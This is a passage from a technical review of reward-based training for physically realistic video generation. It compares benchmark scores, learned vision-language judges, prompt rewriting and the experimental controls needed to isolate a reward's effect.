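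Scores from a single benchmark can be just as hard to compare. On VideoPhy-2, Cai and colleagues measured 0.123 for Wan2.1 1.3B, while Meng and colleagues reported a starting score of 0.234 for the same generator. *PhyPrompt* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.322 for CogVideoX-2B. That older generator should be weaker than the 14-billion-weight Wan2.1, which scored only 0.129 in Cai and colleagues' test. Differences in set-up probably explain most of these gaps. For example, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of the prompts and converted every video to four frames per second, which may hide brief errors.

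### What fine-tuning achieves on its own

In the systems trained on a narrow kind of motion, most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which preceded training with the physics reward. Fine-tuning accounted for between 79 and 92 per cent of the gain for PISA's flow reward, PhysRVG, and PhysMaster on falling objects. On more varied scenes, it accounted for roughly a third of the gain for PhysMaster and for PhyGDPO on the small version of Wan2.1. A few thousand clips of falling objects cover nearly everything that a test of falling objects requires, but no collection of that size covers sports, cooking and breaking glass.

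The large shares partly reflect the order of the stages, because whichever stage comes first removes the easy errors, such as an object that never falls. When Li and Chen left out the separate fine-tuning stage, PISA's rewards reduced trajectory error on Cosmos-Predict2.5 by 15 to 35 per cent more than fine-tuning did, so a reward can take the place of fine-tuning.

The gain from the physics reward is best measured by comparing the reward-trained model with one fine-tuned for equally long without the reward. Few papers report this comparison. The NewtonRewards and PhysRVG experiments, for example, do not include it.

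Comparison with an untrained generator can also understate a reward's effect. In the experiments by Furuta and colleagues, DPO with AI feedback gained 10 points over the untrained generator, but nearly 15 over a generator fine-tuned on its own videos without a reward.

### Tests that resemble the reward

A test can share a formula, a measuring network or a judge with the reward. PhysRVG's path error is its reward without the collision weights, and PISA's mask reward is nearly the same as IoU. The judge that scores VideoPhy-2 was derived from the one that set PhyGDPO's training weights. Some resemblance is harmless. If a ball is meant to follow the recorded path, distance from that path is the right measure. But if the reward and the test share an error, training can exploit it and raise the test score without improving the physics.

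A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that a judge's score is a video's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that the score has a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. If the relation is linear, a video that scores one point higher is better by only $\rho^2$ points on average. Now let a second, equally accurate judge test the result, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two judges' errors. The second judge will report a gain of

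$$\rho^2 + c\,(1-\rho^2).$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, the real improvement is 0.36 points. A test judge with unrelated errors would measure a gain of 0.36, one with $c = 0.5$ would measure 0.68, and the original judge would measure the full 1 point. These figures apply to selection among existing videos. Training may do worse, because it can move the generator towards videos on which the judge makes larger errors.

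PhyGDPO's gain is the best supported of those in the table, because unrelated judges and human participants also favored it over the untrained generator.

### What learned judges miss

Several studies from 2026 indicate how accurate learned judges are in practice. In March, *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared ten vision-language models with sixteen untrained viewers at judging whether video clips looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real, and half were generated videos selected for their clear physical errors. Five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, made the generated videos from the first frames and captions of real clips.

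The score is the percentage of real clips that a judge calls realistic minus the percentage of flawed clips that it calls realistic, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. The viewers scored 25 to 37 on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and 48 to 62 on first-person clips. The best models scored 19 on third-person clips and 10 on first-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4 per cent of the flawed third-person clips and 90.1 per cent of the flawed first-person ones. Sampling the frames differently or letting the models reason for longer helped little.

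The viewers also scored well below 100, the score for perfect separation. But a judge that passes nearly every video provides little signal for training.

An October study, *EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weakness in a newer judge. The study tested six generators on first-person videos of household tasks, such as packing a toothbrush into a travel case. Its judge, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, runs four physics checks in order and stops at the first failure. On 600 generated and real videos, the judge's physics scores were on average 24.1 points out of 100 higher than those of human raters.

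To test the judge on known violations, Irawan and colleagues edited 30 real recordings in three ways:

| Edit | Share of videos in which the physics score fell |
|---|---|
| Cutting out 1.5 seconds, so that objects jump | 7% |
| Swapping two neighbouring 1.5-second segments | 10% |
| Overlaying an earlier frame for 2 seconds, so that objects appear double | 55% |
| None | 0% |

Sparse sampling probably explains most of the misses. The judge starts from 24 evenly spaced frames, and in a 15-second clip an object could fall about 2 metres between sampled frames. The judge can request a closer look through the software. It detected 10 of 13 doubled objects when it did so, but it rarely inspected the cuts.

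For training, the pattern of the judge's errors matters more than their average. If the judge scored every video 24 points too high, the error would cancel out when GRPO or DPO compares videos. But training against a judge that detects doubled objects and misses jumps would remove the doubled objects and leave most of the jumps.

The judge ranked the six generators almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.94, so it is useful for benchmarks. A reward must rank individual videos from one generator, which is harder. For these rankings, the judge's combined score for task and physics had a correlation with human judgments of between 0.44 and 0.67 for five generators and 0.13 for the sixth. Running the judge again on the same video changed its score by about 10 points.

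Judges also differ in which errors they recognise. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (June 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues had 16 vision-language models each describe the physical errors they found in 200 VideoPhy-2 videos. A language model sorted each judge's descriptions into categories, then dropped, merged or redefined the categories whose scores did not track human ratings. On 100 other videos, scores based on these categories had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.315, compared with 0.239 for scores based on four fixed areas of physics. Most of the individual gains are small for a test of 100 videos, but the correlation rose for all 16 models.

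Even with the fitted categories, the correlations ranged only from 0.138 to 0.484. In the simple model above, with a judge whose correlation is 0.315, each point of reward gained would bring about a tenth of a point of real improvement. Noise in the human ratings makes this estimate somewhat too low. Only two of the 16 models had categories that included buoyancy or surface tension, so most would make poor rewards for floating objects or droplets.

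The judges can be even less accurate on unfamiliar material. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of generated robot videos. These ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with the scores from VideoCon-Physics, the judge used to train PhyGDPO, and 0.09 with those from the VideoPhy-2 judge used to test it. Both judges come from work on general video, so they may be much more accurate on PhyGDPO's sports and everyday scenes.

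*ROBOJUDGE* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised video judges with human physics ratings on 800 other videos of robots and human hands, and found correlations of at most 0.42. It also tested the similarity between V-JEPA features of the generated and reference videos, the kind of comparison in NewtonRewards' "mass" term, and found a correlation of 0.37.

### Judges trained or prompted for specific laws

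Judges can do much better with narrower questions. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) divided physics into 13 laws, including gravity, the continuity of liquids and the consistency of shadows, and wrote two or three questions about visible details for each. They also collected ratings from 459 people on 2,000 videos by eight generators. With the detailed questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score for fluid scenes rose from 1.86 to 3.29 on a five-point scale, much closer to the human average of 3.57. For optics, its average rose from 2.64 to 3.28, compared with 3.62 for people.

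Gemini was therefore too harsh in this study. In one video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, it gave the lowest possible score to both the reflection and the shadow, although people rated them 4.7 and 4.3. A reward from such a judge would sometimes penalize correct physics. In *Physion-Eval*, by contrast, Gemini 3.0 Pro was too lenient.

Lin and colleagues then trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the ratings for seven of the generators and tested it on the eighth, Veo 3.1. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good calibration, but close averages don't show how well PhyJudge-9B would rank the videos in a GRPO group. A judge that gave every video the average human score would match the averages exactly and still be unable to tell a correct fall from an impossible one.

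Chu and colleagues trained a judge, WorldPhyReward, on more than 10,000 human ratings of robot videos, and it provides better evidence on individual videos. Its scores correlated with the human physics scores at 0.62. In 50 pairs of videos from generators outside its training data, its choice matched people's in 38, while the next best specialised judge matched them in 28.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to WorldPhyReward without special training, agreeing with people on 71.1 per cent of individual ratings, compared with 73.7 per cent. It did better than WorldPhyReward on support and motion, the category that covers falls and collisions (69.0 against 65.8 per cent). Special training may also help less on other videos. RoboJudge-9B, which Ma and colleagues trained, reached a correlation of 0.645 with human physics ratings on their own benchmark but only 0.43 on Chu and colleagues' videos, although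 the two studies used different rating scales. Chu and colleagues have not yet used their judge to train a video generator, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

### Better prompts for an unchanged generator

PhyPrompt, from March 2026, raised physics scores without changing the generator at all. Like HiPhy, it trains a language model to rewrite the user's prompt. The language model, Qwen2.5 7B, first learned from 160 worked examples of adding physical detail. Then Wu and colleagues trained it with GRPO. It wrote four versions of each prompt, CogVideoX-2B made a video from each, and VideoPhy-2's judge scored the videos for agreement with the prompt ($r_{sa}$) and physical commonsense ($r_{pc}$). The reward was

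$$R = w\,r_{sa} + (1-w)\,r_{pc}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha t/T},$$

where $t$ is the current training step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha$ the rate at which the emphasis moves from agreement to physics. The table gives the percentage of 500 videos that passed each test.

| Prompts given to CogVideoX-2B | Physics | Agreement with prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 43.4 | 32.2 |
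| Rewritten by untrained Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6 | 44.8 | 34.2 |
| Rewriter trained for physics only | 65.2 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| PhyPrompt | 66.8 | 47.8 | 40.8 |

The untrained rewriter accounted for 8.8 of the 11 points gained on physics, and training it for physics alone added only 0.6 more. PhyPrompt's training mainly increased the share of videos that passed both tests, where the untrained rewriter accounted for 2.0 of the 8.6 points gained. The gain from training is also less certain, because the same judge provided the reward and scored the test, and only the trained rewriter could adapt to that judge.

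With other generators, the trained rewriter also raised the share of videos that passed both tests, by 5.0 points on VideoCrafter2, 2.6 on CogVideoX-5B and 2.4 on Lavie. The last two gains amount to only 13 and 12 videos.

CogVideoX-2B's weights never changed, so it could already make all the additional videos that passed. One of Wu and colleagues' prompts asked for wine poured into a glass, but in the video the level hardly rose. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the level rises steadily, the video showed it rising steadily.

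A higher VideoPhy-2 score after training a generator's weights is therefore weak evidence that the generator has learned new physics. It may have learned to do from a short prompt what it could already do from a detailed one. Researchers could check this by giving the generator detailed rewrites of the prompts before and after training. If the two versions then scored the same, training would mostly have brought out existing ability.

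This explanation works less well for PISA and PhysRVG. A prompt can describe a ball bouncing, but it can't readily specify where the ball should be in each frame, so better wording is unlikely to produce their reductions in trajectory or path error.

### Controls for a convincing study

No system in the table was tested with all the controls needed to isolate the effect of its reward. The most basic control is a second copy of the generator that starts from the same weights and trains on the same clips with the ordinary loss. Both copies should get the same computing time rather than the same number of updates, because an update with a reward usually takes more computation. For methods that train on a generator's own videos, a third copy could receive the same rewards in shuffled order, which would remove the information in the reward while keeping the videos and training method the same.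 Several runs of each version would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The main test should not use the networks that take measurements for the reward, or a judge trained on related ratings. Human ratings would be a good test of a reward based on tracking, and paths measured from filmed experiments would be a good test of a reward based on a judge. Developers should also choose their settings before they see the results, which did not happen in the PhyGDPO experiments.

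Some test events should differ in kind from those in training. The wider test ranges for PISA and NewtonRewards covered only the kinds of motion used in training. A generator trained on falls and slides could be tested on pouring, floating or bouncing. Results should be reported separately for each kind of event, because an overall score can hide large differences. In PhyGround's human ratings, Veo 3.1 and the largest Wan2.2 model tied overall at 3.28, but Veo 3.1 scored 0.47 points higher on fluids and 0.11 lower on solid objects.

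Finally, people should rate the videos in random order, mixed with real footage, without knowing which version of the generator made them. Small panels give unreliable scores. When Lin and colleagues reduced their panel to 20 people, the generators' scores typically shifted by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. That is twice the gain in physical commonsense that Meng and colleagues reported, also on a five-point scale.

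Raters should judge separately whether the requested event took place, as in the test for avoidance. In *PHYSICSLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate robot videos whose prompts specified a property that the first frame did not show, such as tea as thick as molasses. Of the 47 videos that people found physically plausible, 34 did not show the property. The generator with the highest average plausibility, a small version of MAGI, completed the task in only 6.7 per cent of its videos, and its robot often barely moved.
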